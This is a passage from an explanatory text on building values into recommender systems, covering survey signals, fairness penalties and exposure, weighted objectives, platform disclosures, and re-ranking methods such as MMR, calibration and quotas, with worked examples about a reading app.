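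Most clicks have no survey answer, so the team has to fill the gaps with predictions. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a one-day workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms. Five of the seven already used surveys about individual items. One said that its models' predictions typically had a weak correlation, about 0.2, with people's actual answers. Several had found that the same model performed differently on different kinds of content, such as cats and politics.

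The question also has to separate good items from adequate ones. Participants said that people almost always answer 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" is an easy standard to meet. YouTube has dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives as answers, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

Survey answers look more neutral than they are, because the company picks the question. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous one whose answers justify a controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have said the company chose its "good for the world" question because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation.

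A blended label mixes prediction with policy, as the regulariser on the value signal did, and changing β requires retraining the model.

### Two objectives in one loss

Engineers can instead keep the two sets of labels apart and mix the forces they exert during training. On the pair A and C, the click objective pushes A up with a force of 0.43 and the value objective pushes C up with 0.57. If the value objective has a share α of the total, the net force on A is

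(1 − α) × 0.43 − α × 0.57 = 0.43 − α

Training still widens A's lead at α = 0.3 but narrows it at α = 0.6. If the model trained only on this pair, C would end up ranked above A whenever α was above 0.5.

That threshold doesn't depend on how much better each article is, because a pair records only which article won. C loses to A by 0.3 on clicks but beats it by 0.8 on value. If the engineers multiply each force by the size of the difference, C ranks first once α passes 0.27, which is also where it overtakes A in a weighted sum of the two columns.

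Another option is to maximise clicks subject to a floor on value. The training software then adjusts α, raising it when the average value of the recommended articles is below the floor and lowering it when the average is above. A floor is easier to debate than a weight, because people who have never seen the code can understand "at least 60% of what we show should be worth the reader's time". The loss of clicks is harder to predict. If the app has few worthwhile articles on some subject, meeting the floor there could greatly reduce clicks. A floor on the average also allows some readers to get far less value than others.

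### Fair comparisons between groups

A term in the loss can protect the people who make the items too. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*, tested one at Google on a large live recommender. They were concerned about a group that supplied about 0.2% of the items. Their basic measure is

pairwise accuracy = probability that the model ranks a clicked item above an unclicked one

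The model is fair by this measure if its accuracy is the same whichever group the clicked item belongs to. The researchers compared only items that people had engaged with equally after the click, so that clickbait wouldn't count as a success. To collect unbiased data, they showed a small share of users two randomly chosen candidates in second and third place, in random order, and recorded which one people clicked.

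Overall accuracy can hide a problem. Suppose a list has three red items and three blue ones. In one case the order is red, red, blue, red, blue, blue, and the person clicks the third red item. In another the order is red, red, red, blue, blue, blue, and the person clicks the first blue one. The clicked item is fourth both times, so accuracy is 2/5 in each. But in the second case every red item beats the blue one the person wanted. Beutel and colleagues therefore measured pairs from different groups separately, and added this penalty to the loss:

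penalty = |correlation between m and g|

Here m is the clicked item's score minus the unclicked item's score, and g is 1 if the clicked item comes from the small group and −1 if it comes from the large one. If m averages 0.3 when the clicked item is from the large group and 0.1 when it is from the small group, m and g are correlated and the loss goes up.

Before the change, the model's accuracy on mixed pairs was 35.6% higher when the clicked item came from the large group. The penalty cut that advantage to 2.6%. Over all pairs, the advantage fell from 8.3% to 2.5%, while within groups it rose slightly, from 14.9% to 16.7%. Engagement stayed about the same in most of the live tests, though a group with 0.2% of the items could hardly have affected it much.

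Part of the gap closed because the model became less accurate for the large group. It also began to rank the small group's items higher more often than people chose them. Beutel and colleagues considered this a reasonable tradeoff for making sure that people who want those items can find them, and their mathematics suggests that some such tradeoff is hard to avoid. Suppose people click on 50% of one group's items and 40% of the other's, and a model predicts 50% for every item in the first group and 40% for every item in the second. Its predictions are right on average for both groups, yet it ranks every item in the first group above every item in the second. Penalties on rating errors, such as Yao and Huang's, therefore can't guarantee a fair ranking.

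The penalty's main practical advantage is that it needs group labels only for the training pairs. Google knew the group of only a small percentage of items, so it could not use any method that checks an item's group each time a list is built.

### Fairness of exposure

Equal accuracy doesn't mean equal attention. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, start with six job applicants, three men with relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 and three women with 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorting by relevance puts all the men first. They define

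exposure of an item = sum over positions k of P(item is in position k) × 1/log₂(k + 1)

using the same discount as NDCG. By this formula the women get 45% less exposure than the men, although their average relevance is only 0.03 lower. (Singh and Joachims give 30%, which is roughly the gap as a share of everyone's exposure.)

No single order can divide attention evenly, so the system chooses among several at random. It first calculates the probability of each item being in each position, using a grid in which every row and column adds up to 1. The best grid is the one with the highest expected relevance that meets a fairness rule. Relevance and exposure are both weighted sums of the probabilities, so finding this grid is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly. The system then splits the grid into ordinary rankings, each with its own probability, and draws one to show.

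There are three possible rules for dividing exposure between groups. Demographic parity requires the groups to have equal average exposure. The second rule makes a group's exposure proportional to its average relevance, and the third makes its expected clicks proportional to its average relevance. If two articles, one from each group, have relevance 0.80 and 0.78 and there are two places to fill, the second rule would put the more relevant article on top in about 53% of visits instead of all of them.

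In a version of the job example, demographic parity reduced the list's discounted relevance by only 0.4%. But it ignores relevance, so it would produce the same ranking if the women's scores were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, and about every second applicant would then be unsuitable. The proportional rules avoid this if the relevance scores are right. Singh and Joachims assume they are, but a real service estimates them from behaviour that may be biased. Group rules also allow large inequalities within a group.

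Later research has questioned the exposure estimates. The formula assumes that attention depends only on position, but items in a list can also affect how much attention their neighbours get. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (Heuss and Sarvi, 2022) introduces FELIX, which looks for a mix of rankings that avoids lists whose exposure can't be estimated reliably, rather than modelling the effect of neighbouring items. FELIX showed far fewer such lists than earlier methods did, with no loss of fairness or usefulness.

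Newer methods often build exposure into training. FairDual, for instance, tries to raise the exposure of whichever providers have least. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*, compared eight fairness methods on data about games, beer and Amazon products, and found that the choice of inequality measure often changed which method looked fairer. Their index has a setting that makes it more sensitive either to providers with very little exposure or to those with a great deal. Here it is applied to two invented methods and four publishers, with exposure relative to the average:

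| Method | Exposure of the four publishers | Inequality, stressing the least exposed | Inequality, stressing the most exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1, 1.3, 1.3, 1.3 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Second | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 2.2 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

The first method gives one publisher almost no exposure, while the second gives one publisher far more than the others. A team has to decide which outcome it objects to before it can call either method fairer.

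### Adding up predictions

Platforms most often add a value to the weighted sum of predictions. For the reading app,

score = (1 − λ) × click + λ × value

At λ = 0.3 the order is C, A, B, D, E. The reader sees the same three articles as before, but C moves to the top, where it gets the most attention. At λ = 0.6 the order is C, E, B, D, A. E replaces A on the screen. Expected clicks fall from 2.3 to 1.7, and total value rises from 1.3 to 2.0.

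Varying λ from 0 to 1 doesn't produce every reasonable compromise. The table lists all the sets of three that no other set matches or beats on both criteria.

| Articles shown | Expected clicks | Total value | Values of λ that select this set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2.3 | 1.3 | Below 0.46 |
| A, C, D | 2.0 | 1.4 | None |
| B, C, D | 1.9 | 1.6 | None |
| A, C, E | 1.8 | 1.8 | None |
| B, C, E | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.46 to 0.75 |
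| C, D, E | 1.4 | 2.1 | Above 0.75 |

Suppose the app's managers will accept a loss of at most 0.5 clicks. The set of A, C and E would suit them, but no weight selects it, because one of the more extreme sets always has a higher weighted sum. Requiring a total value of at least 1.8 would select it.

This gap matters less for a service that only has to meet the standard on average over many visits. If the app shows B, C and E on five visits out of six and A, B and C on the sixth, it averages 1.8 clicks and a value of 1.88, which is slightly better than showing A, C and E every time. The gap remains a problem when each list has to meet the standard by itself.

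YouTube's 2019 ranker multiplies its predictions instead of adding them. A weighted product raises each prediction to the power of its weight, so one very low prediction pulls down the whole score. With weights of 0.7 on clicks and 0.3 on value, the reading app would show C, B and D, a set that addition can't produce. Item A drops out because its clicks can't make up for its low value signal of 0.1. Multiplying therefore partly addresses Li and Gao's complaint that enough predicted engagement can outweigh anything else.

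Zhao and colleagues divide YouTube's predictions into engagement, such as clicks and watch time, and satisfaction, such as likes, dismissals and ratings. A single model makes all the predictions using several small networks, called experts. It learns how much to rely on each expert for each prediction, so that learning to predict clicks interferes less with learning to predict ratings. In live tests against a smaller model without experts, a version with eight experts raised the engagement measure by 0.45% and satisfaction in surveys by 3.07%. A model of the same size without experts raised them by 0.1% and 1.89%, so much of the gain in satisfaction came from using a bigger model. Staff manually tuned the weights that determine how much each prediction counts in the ranking.

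### What a weight means

A prediction's influence on the ranking depends on both its weight and how much it varies between articles, so with a λ of 0.6, value would account for 60% of the ranking only by coincidence.

Suppose the app replaces the true value signals with a survey model's predictions, which lie only a fifth as far from 0.5. A gets 0.42 instead of 0.1, and C gets 0.58 instead of 0.9. At λ = 0.6 the order is now A, B, C, D, E, the same as ranking by clicks alone. Raising λ to 0.88 would restore the earlier order. But if the predictions are close to 0.5 because the model has little information about what readers find worthwhile, a high λ gives too much weight to unreliable predictions.

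Correlated predictions can weaken the influence of value without changing its weight. If an engineer adds predicted likes to the formula with a weight of 0.4, and they equal predicted clicks, clicks effectively count twice. The app goes back to showing C, B and A. A team that reviews only the value weight would miss this, because that weight is still 0.6.

Random error matters as well. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, model a system that has to decide which of two items to show a user first. Each behaviour has a value-faithfulness, which measures how much likelier people are to do it with the item they value more. If errors in the different predictions are independent, the best weights for the user are proportional to

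value-faithfulness / variance of the prediction error

Suppose survey answers have a faithfulness of 0.6 and an error variance of 0.3, while clicks have a faithfulness of 0.2 and an error variance of 0.05. The ratios of faithfulness to error variance are 2 for survey answers and 4 for clicks, so clicks should get twice the weight even though they are a third as faithful. This is a good reason to collect more survey data before raising the value weight.

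Milli and colleagues also let producers game the system, for example by writing clickbait titles. In their model this does not affect the user, because both producers make the same effort and the effects cancel out. The producers do better when the weight is on behaviours that are hard to manipulate. The result for users depends on both producers finding manipulation equally easy, which seems unlikely when a spam farm competes with a local newspaper.

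They tested the formula on links that people shared on Facebook in 2017, treating a "love" reaction as the sign that someone valued a link. Weights that took error into account delivered more value than either weights based on faithfulness alone or the weights Facebook used at the time. The top links also contained less misinformation and came from better-quality sites, though the formula wasn't designed to achieve either. Still, the test wasn't personalised and no real feed changed. "Love" is also a convenient standard, since people seldom give it to the angry posts that caused Facebook so much trouble.

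Some companies use software to search for the weights. *Online parameter selection for web-based ranking problems* (Agarwal et al., 2018) describes a LinkedIn system that took 36 hours to do a search that had taken a developer seven days by hand. The paper says the system eliminated manual tuning, although KDnuggets' *Autotuning for Multi-Objective Optimization on LinkedIn's Feed Ranking* (2020) still describes engineers as having balanced the feed's objectives by hand. Automatic tuning still requires a value judgment, because somebody has to tell the software which results to aim for and how much of one to give up for another.

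### What platforms have disclosed

When Facebook introduced emoji reactions, it counted each one as five likes. Milli and colleagues cite internal evidence that the high weight on "angry" led to more misinformation, toxicity and low-quality content. In 2018 the company changed its weights again to favour "meaningful social interactions". BuzzFeed's chief executive warned that the change was helping divisive posts spread, and according to leaked documents, political parties in Europe felt it had forced them to be more negative.

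The benefits Facebook had hoped for were small. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal comparison in which the change raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between those with the new ranking and a group that had not had it for six months. In 2021 Facebook stopped promoting political posts based on predicted comments and shares. Comments are a poor measure of meaningful interaction if people comment mostly to argue, as the evidence on replies from X suggests they often do.

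Platforms also rank items by quality scores, which are the same for every user. Google pays people to rate search results, YouTube predicts whether a video is "authoritative" or tabloid-style, and LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares knowledge or advice. Facebook has compared the traffic it sends to a website with the traffic the site gets elsewhere, since a site that depends on Facebook for its readers may be a content farm.

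Some published results are encouraging. In a 15-day test on political posts in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to the survey question of whether a post was "worth your time" to its ranking, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. In another test, it ranked posts using predictions of which ones people would dismiss with the small X in the corner. This raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3% and cut viral inflammatory content by 8–10%, even though people use negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones.

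The evidence is weaker for the claim that would matter most to a company, that ranking on surveys keeps users coming back. Several platforms at the workshop said that at least one of their survey models was correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence. Many of them work at platforms, and participants in a workshop on promising signals are likely to talk more about the signals that worked.

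X has published more of its formula than any of these companies. *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reported that in the 2023 release a reply counted as much as 27 reposts, and a reply that the post's author answered counted as much as 75. Li and Gao use a reply weight of 13.5, half of CSMaP's 27, probably because the company changed the figure after the release. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* notes that the company updated the file soon after releasing it. The institute approved of the high weight on negative feedback, because it lets people improve their feeds by marking what they don't want.

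X published the code for a new system in January 2026, and Elon Musk promised to publish updated code every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the guide to the code, describes a model based on Grok that ranks posts from followed and unfollowed accounts together. The May update added software that runs the whole process from retrieval to ranking, and components that analyse content and place advertisements. The final score is still a weighted sum, but it now covers 19 kinds of engagement, with negative weights for actions such as blocking an author or reporting a post. In August X published new weights, including the lower weight for replies.

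All 19 terms in the sum are predictions of what people do, so adding a value based on people's later survey answers about whether a post was worth seeing would require a new prediction as well as a new weight. The German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, in *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, doubts that partial publication makes the ranking clear, since Grok's role in it remains uncertain. The weights are easier to inspect than the large model that reads a user's history and outputs the 19 probabilities.

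### Outcomes that arrive late

A ranker can learn from clicks within minutes, but it may take months to find out whether readers are better off. Companies usually test a change for one or two weeks before launching it, and the early result can be the opposite of the long-term one. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above the comparison group's. Facebook removed some of its quality terms for a random group of users, who saw about 0.4% more posts after a month but were less active than everyone else after two years.

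The usual solution is to find an early signal that predicts the late outcome. The reading app could compare each past experiment's effect on first-week survey answers with its effect on well-being six months later. Suppose every extra percentage point of "worth my time" answers was associated with a gain of 0.02 points on a well-being scale. If a new ranking raises those answers by three percentage points in its first week, the app can forecast a well-being gain of 0.06 points without waiting six months. It can also use the survey prediction as the value term in its formula.

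The forecast is reliable only if well-being responds to the new ranking as it did to the old ones. Using experiments to estimate the relationship helps, because a simple comparison of satisfied and dissatisfied readers might show only that people who are doing well in life give kinder answers, not that the articles helped them. But even a relationship found in experiments can stop holding once the app ranks by the early signal, since flattering articles might get high survey scores without doing readers much good.

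A learning-to-rank system may have very little signal from which to learn about well-being. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. An experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group to reliably detect an effect of 0.05, and about 157,000 to detect one of 0.01. They warn that such results don't show that platforms have no effect, partly because these experiments don't capture how publishers respond to a ranking. A small average effect can also hide a large effect on a few vulnerable people.

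One platform at the workshop advised that "a narrow scope works". A platform can reduce how often strangers send teenagers unwanted messages, but raising general well-being is quite difficult. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, reports of people comparing themselves unfavourably with others fell by 2%, while well-being didn't change. Another platform suggested asking people about their last session. This is broader than asking about one post, and the answers are more likely to change with ranking than answers about their life. The reading app could ask its readers each Sunday whether they were glad of the time they spent on it that week, and look for the articles that predict a yes.

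## Re-ranking the finished list

If the reading app picks three articles about the same event, it can serve readers badly even if they are almost sure to be glad of each one. Scoring articles one at a time can't prevent this, because repetition depends on the whole list. Fair exposure for publishers and a balance of political opinion do too. Models trained on single items or pairs aren't trained on whole lists, so engineers usually handle these values in re-ranking.

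A re-ranker needs only candidates, their scores and a label for whatever its rule concerns, such as topic or publisher. The scores can come from latent factors, a content profile or a learned ranker. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, reviewed 53 papers on calibration, which researchers mostly implement as re-ranking. Almost 90% tested it on a collaborative filter and about 10% on a content-based recommender. The most common base models included one that trains on pairs.

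### Trading relevance against repetition

Imagine a reporter who searches a news archive for airline disasters and gets more than 30 documents about the same crash before the first one about any other. Goldstein and Carbonell, in *Summarization*, use this example to motivate maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which builds a list one item at a time. At each step it adds the item with the highest

(1 − λ) × relevance − λ × similarity to the closest item already chosen

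(They attach λ to relevance, but here a higher λ means more diversity.) Suppose articles A and B cover the same political scandal and have a similarity of 0.9, while every other pair has a similarity of 0.1. Relevance is the predicted click probability, and λ is 0.3. Article A goes first because the list is still empty, so it has nothing to repeat.

| Article | Score for second place | Score for third place |
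|---|---|---|
| B | 0.56 − 0.27 = 0.29 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.42 − 0.03 = 0.39 | Already chosen |
| D | 0.35 − 0.03 = 0.32 | 0.32 |
| E | 0.21 − 0.03 = 0.18 | 0.18 |

The app shows A, C and D, and drops B even though B has the second-highest click probability. Total value rises from 1.3 to 1.4, but only by chance, because the formula ignores the value signal. That is also why A stays first even though only one reader in ten was glad of it.

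Goldstein and Carbonell tried MMR on Reuters articles about Brazil's debt. With λ at 0.3, a duplicate article fell from ninth to nineteenth out of 20. In a pilot with five students, four chose MMR for their last search, and the fifth preferred the ordinary ranking because it kept similar stories together. Five students are too few to settle which ranking people prefer, but someone following one story may want the repetition, as the fifth student did.

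MMR compares each candidate only with the closest item already chosen. A determinantal point process (DPP) scores the whole set:

score of a set = 2θ × (sum of the items' scores) + ln det(S)

S is the matrix of similarities between the items in the set. Its determinant, det(S), shrinks towards zero as the items become more alike. For two items with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is 0.19 for A and B and 0.99 for A and C. The parameter θ sets how much relevance counts, and the pair A and C scores higher than A and B unless θ is above about 4.1.

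*Representation Online Matters* (Silva, Juneja and colleagues, 2023) describes how Pinterest uses a DPP to show a wider range of skin tones in fashion and beauty results. Pinterest's first version used a simpler round-robin, which splits the ranked list into one sub-list per group and takes the top item from each in turn. Round-robin is fast, but it gives the groups equal turns no matter how much relevance is lost, and the number of sub-lists multiplies with each new attribute. Pinterest also has to decide when to diversify, and a search for home decor, for example, doesn't trigger the skin-tone rule.

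### Matching the mix of a person's interests

Calibration aims to make the mix of items in a list match the mix of a person's interests. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018) gives the example of someone who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films, and who might expect about seven romances in a list of ten. Diversity has no such target, since a list can always include one more topic the person has never shown interest in.

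A recommender trained for accuracy may well show ten romances. Given only the 70:30 split, it would be right 70% of the time if it always predicted romance, but only 58% of the time if it predicted the two genres in proportion (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). More information about the films doesn't necessarily bring action films into the list. In a large set of film ratings, Steck found that the most popular film in a genre was about 2.1 times as likely to be watched as the tenth most popular. This person is 2.33 times as likely to choose romance as action, so even the tenth most popular romance ranks above the most popular action film.

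Steck measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

miscalibration = sum over categories of p × ln(p / q)

Here p is a category's share of the person's history and q is its share of the list. The formula fails when q is zero, so Steck mixes 1% of p into q. For a reader whose history is 70% politics and 30% science, lists of ten articles score as follows.

| Politics : science | Miscalibration |
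|---|---|
| 10 : 0 | 1.13 |
| 8 : 2 | 0.028 |
| 7 : 3 | 0 |
| 6 : 4 | 0.021 |
| 5 : 5 | 0.081 |

Leaving out science altogether is about 40 times as bad as showing one science article too few. The even split scores worse than 8:2, although a diversity measure would rate it higher.

The re-ranker then looks for the list with the highest

(1 − λ) × (sum of scores) − λ × miscalibration

There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten items from 100, so the software builds the list one item at a time, each time adding the item that raises the formula's score most. This takes 955 evaluations. For a closely related objective, this greedy method always achieves at least 63% of the best possible score.

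In Steck's test, a λ of 0.2 cut the average miscalibration of the top ten from 0.677 to 0.465 without reducing recall (the share of watched films that appeared in the list). A λ of 0.99 cut miscalibration to 0.054, but recall fell from 0.209 to 0.090. Steck suggests increasing λ down the list, so that the first few items stay close to the original ranking and later ones cover the user's lesser interests.

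Calibration is a flawed way to build in values because it aims to match past behaviour. If 60% of what a reader clicked was moreish material that she regretted, a perfectly calibrated list is 60% moreish. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach add that calibration can reduce diversity for someone with a single interest and may preserve existing bias on a job site.

The target can be changed, though. Steck's formula can weight each item in the history separately, and he suggests giving recent items more weight. The reading app could base the weights on survey answers instead. If the reader found 20% of the political articles worth her time and 80% of the science ones, her history of 70% politics and 30% science would become a target of 37% politics and 63% science. Steck also proposes mixing in a small share of every category, so that people see something outside their past interests. One of the papers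 in the 2025 survey combines each person's target with one set by domain experts, which lets an editor influence the list without ignoring the reader.

Other researchers calibrate to popularity, so that the list matches the mix of hits and obscure items in a person's history. The only field test of any calibration method that the survey found was of popularity calibration, in *Evaluating The Effects of Calibrated Popularity Bias Mitigation* by Klimashevskaia, Elahi and colleagues (2023).

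### Quotas

A quota sets a minimum number of places for items that meet some condition. Suppose the app requires two of the three articles it shows to have a value signal of at least 0.8. The software reserves two places for the qualifying articles with the most predicted clicks, fills the third with whichever remaining article has the most, and sorts all three by predicted clicks. Only C and E qualify, and A has the most predicted clicks of the others, so the list is A, C, E. Compared with ranking by clicks alone, expected clicks fall from 2.3 to 1.8 and total value rises from 1.3 to 1.8.

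No weight in a weighted sum could produce this compromise. A quota is also easy to explain and check, since anyone with the labels can count the qualifying articles on the screen.

However, the threshold ignores how far an article falls below it, so D, at 0.4, counts for no more than A, at 0.1. If a few new survey answers pull E down to 0.79, no list of three can meet the quota, and the software needs a fallback, such as showing every qualifying article there is. Pinterest's round-robin has the same problem when a sub-list runs out, and either skips that group or merges it with a neighbouring one.

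This quota also doesn't control order, so A still gets the most attention. FA\*IR, one of the re-rankers that Mansoury and colleagues tested, applies a minimum to every prefix of the list (the first item, the first two and so on). If the app required both of the first two articles to qualify, it would show C, E and A, with the same totals but A in last place.

### What diversity means for news

For some values, the hard part is deciding what the right mix would be. In *Recommenders with a mission*, Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020) argue that the right mix of news depends on what one thinks democracy requires of citizens. They use four models of democracy. In the liberal model, citizens know best what they need, and it is fine if they mostly choose entertainment such as cat videos. In the participatory model, citizens should take an active part in public life, so they should know about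 the same issues. In the deliberative model, they should weigh opposing views calmly and look for agreement. In the critical model, they should hear from people whom the powerful usually drown out, in an angry tone if need be.

The researchers propose five measures. Calibration extends Steck's measure to cover how complex the articles are. Fragmentation measures how little the news stories shown to different readers overlap. Activation measures how emotional the recommended articles are compared with all available articles. Representation compares the mix of opinions in the recommended articles with a target mix, and alternative voices measures how often those articles mention people from minority groups.

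| Measure | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match to the reader's topics | Close | Looser | – | – |
| Fragmentation | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Activation | – | Moderate | Low | High |
| Opinions represented | – | In proportion to society | Equally | In inverse proportion |
| Alternative voices | – | Some | – | Many |

Representation uses the same KL formula as calibration, but p is now the target share of each opinion. Suppose that 75% of the available articles on a new road support it and 25% oppose it, and a reader's list has the same split. Ignoring the small correction for zeros, the list scores 0 under the participatory model, which is a perfect score. It scores 0.14 under the deliberative model, whose target is 50:50, and 0.55 under the critical model, which reverses the original shares to 25:75. A re-ranker could minimise any of these three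 scores by substituting it for miscalibration in Steck's objective. Vrijenhoek and colleagues say that no model is inherently better and leave the choice to the media company.

The formula for alternative voices is

(minority mentions shown / minority mentions available) / (majority mentions shown / majority mentions available)

If the pool mentions minority people 20 times and others 80 times, and the list mentions them 4 and 8 times, the score is 0.2/0.1 = 2. Mentions of minority people are then twice as likely to get from the pool to the list. The paper's text at one point gives the opposite reading of scores above 1, which must be a slip. But a mention counts even if the article is hostile or quotes only other people's opinions of the group. Identifying who belongs to a minority is harder still, and software that guesses from names misclassifies many people.

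Activation is also a rough proxy. It measures how emotional the text is, on the assumption that emotional articles move people to act. Twitter's engagement ranking selected angrier political tweets, so it would probably have scored high on this measure, though no one intended it to serve critical democracy.

Of the original five measures, only fragmentation depends on an item's position. According to *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025), a later framework called RADio\* fixes this. RADio's scores run from 0 to 1, but *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) points out that neither end is inherently good or bad. *D-RDW* (2025) therefore had to set target values to determine which news recommender was best when it compared them with and without re-ranking.

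### What candidate generation leaves out

All of these methods choose only from the candidates they receive. If candidate generation passes on only A, B and C, the app can't meet its quota, because C is the only qualifying article. E never appears and total value stays at 1.3, whatever order the re-ranker puts them in.

Wang and Joachims (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Fairness in Two-Stage Recommender Systems*, call such a set of candidates "irrecoverably unfair". In their example, a shop's fast first stage underrates small businesses, so too few of their relevant products may get through for any later stage to be fair. A later stage that divides exposure in proportion to the candidates will reproduce the imbalance, even though its own fairness report looks fine.

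Their remedy is to require a minimum number of relevant items per group at candidate generation. For each group, the software takes the shortest list of top-scored items that contains enough relevant ones even by a low estimate. Suppose the app needs five worthwhile articles from small publishers. Judging by past data, their top 20 contain six on average, but the figure could plausibly be as low as four. For the top 30 the low estimate is 5.2, so the app sends 30 to the next stage. The method works even if the scores are biased against the group, though it needs a group label for every item. When data about a group are poor, the service uses more computing time instead of giving the group less exposure, so it has a reason to collect better data.

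In tests on a standard search dataset, only the two versions of this rule consistently found enough relevant items from every group. The guarantee holds on average over many requests, so a particular reader's candidates can still include too few relevant items from some groups.

Pinterest found three ways to get more variety into its candidates. The simplest is to fetch extra items until every group has enough or the search reaches a maximum number of items, which limits how long it takes, and then trim the set by round-robin. The second takes less computation. The search runs on many machines, each of which sends in its best matches, and the software normally discards most of these as it merges them. Instead, it can keep the best few from each group in separate buckets. For text searches, a special operator can require a minimum share of the matches to come from a given group.

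The reading app could keep a bucket for articles with a value signal of at least 0.8. E would then reach the re-ranker along with A, B and C, and the quota would work again. The app would need a value signal, or a prediction of one, for every article in the pool. If no article in the pool reaches 0.8, the app has to commission or license some that do.

### How many candidates to pass on

Calibration papers most often re-rank the top 100 items, though some use as few as 10 and others 1,000. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach found no accepted standard. A short list limits both how much relevance the re-ranker can give up and how much it can improve the list.

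Mansoury and colleagues tested the effect of list length by giving several re-rankers initial lists of 20, 50 and 100 items, from which each produced a final ten. Longer initial lists made the final lists fairer but less accurate. On film ratings, one re-ranker took about 3.7 times as long with 100 items as with 20.

They got a better trade-off by also changing the training data, using the percentile ratings described earlier. On the film data, the FairMatch re-ranker started from 20 items scored by a model trained on percentiles. It recommended 33.5% of the catalogue to at least one person, with an NDCG of 0.11. When it started from 100 items scored by a model trained on ordinary ratings, the figures were 25.3% and 0.068. Some of the difference in accuracy comes from the shorter list alone. The gain in coverage is stronger evidence that percentiles help, because shortening the list would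 normally reduce coverage. A team that keeps lengthening its candidate list to meet a fairness target should probably look at its training data first.

### When to intervene this late

Re-ranking is the natural choice for a team that can't change the model, such as a news site whose recommender comes from a vendor that controls retraining and returns only scores. It also suits rules that may have to change quickly. An editor can add a quota for election coverage and remove it a week later without retraining anything. Outside auditors who can see the candidates, the labels and the final list can check whether the app followed its rule without understanding the model that produced the scores.

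A re-ranking rule should respond to a measured problem. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested one post-processing correction on classifiers for decisions such as lending and admissions. The correction reduced the gap between groups in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap was above 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 where the gap was below 5. Some of the failures on large gaps were due to small groups or to fitting the correction on the training data. A correction can easily be larger than the problem it addresses, though four cases are very few and recommenders may behave differently.

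Re-ranking rules also need monitoring after launch because the underlying model keeps changing. Narla's monitor adds up how far the gap exceeds a limit of 0.11 in each period and raises an alarm when the total passes 0.1. A steady gap of 0.14 adds 0.03 each period, so the alarm goes off in the fourth, even though each reading is only slightly above the limit.

The most useful thing to monitor about a quota is how often it binds, meaning that it changes the list. If the app's quota binds on one request in ten, it is handling exceptions. If it binds on every request, the click model's rankings consistently conflict with the quota, and the re-ranker loses clicks each time it changes the list. The team should then move the value into the training labels or the score, where the model can learn which worthwhile articles each reader is likely to open. Silva and colleagues similarly warn that boosts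 to the scores of under-represented content are easy to add but become a maintenance burden if each is tuned once and never together with the others.

A re-ranker can also meet its quota with the same few items, because it takes the qualifying articles with the most predicted clicks, and these may be much the same for everyone. Li and colleagues warn that a method can improve parity between groups while concentrating exposure on a few providers within them. Suppose two large publishers get an exposure of 1 each, and four small ones get 4, 0, 0 and 0. Both groups average 1, so comparing the averages reveals no inequality, although three of the small publishers get no exposure. The inequality index that Li and colleagues use is the exact sum of inequality between groups and inequality within them, and here all of the inequality is within groups. The reading app could more simply count how many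 different articles filled its quota last week. If C and E took nearly every reserved place, the app could cap how often each one appears or choose at random among the qualifying articles.

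## Comparing the cost in accuracy

The quota in the reading app lowers expected clicks by half a click per list, and most other ways of adding a value also reduce accuracy. It is hard to tell from published figures which method reduces it least, because each study uses its own data and its own definition of a relevant item. Doting comes closest to a like-for-like comparison, by adding the same value profiles to four recommenders and testing them all on the same books.

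### One profile in four models

The data cover 17,673 Goodreads readers, 25,475 books and about 1.38 million English reviews. Doting trained each model on the oldest 80% of every reader's reviews, tuned it on the next 10% and tested it on the latest 10%. The models chose from the whole catalogue. To get the value profile of a list, Doting joined the descriptions of the recommended books and applied the same word dictionary it had used to profile readers from their reviews.

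UserKNN is the neighbour method, and BPRMF is matrix factorisation with a pairwise loss. Both used the value formulas described earlier. DeepFM, which combines factorisation with a neural network, took the profile as extra inputs. SASRec predicts someone's next book from the order of their earlier ones, and Doting added the profile just before the final prediction.

| Model | Alignment (Kendall's tau) without and with the profile | NDCG@10 without and with the profile | Change in NDCG@10 |
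|---|---|---|---|
| UserKNN | 0.269 → 0.327 | 0.0177 → 0.0096 | −46% |
| BPRMF, equal training | 0.336 → 0.352 | 0.0105 → 0.0104 | −1% |
| DeepFM | 0.133 → 0.128 | 0.0036 → 0.0020 | −44% |
| SASRec | 0.289 → 0.327 | 0.0250 → 0.0175 | −30% |

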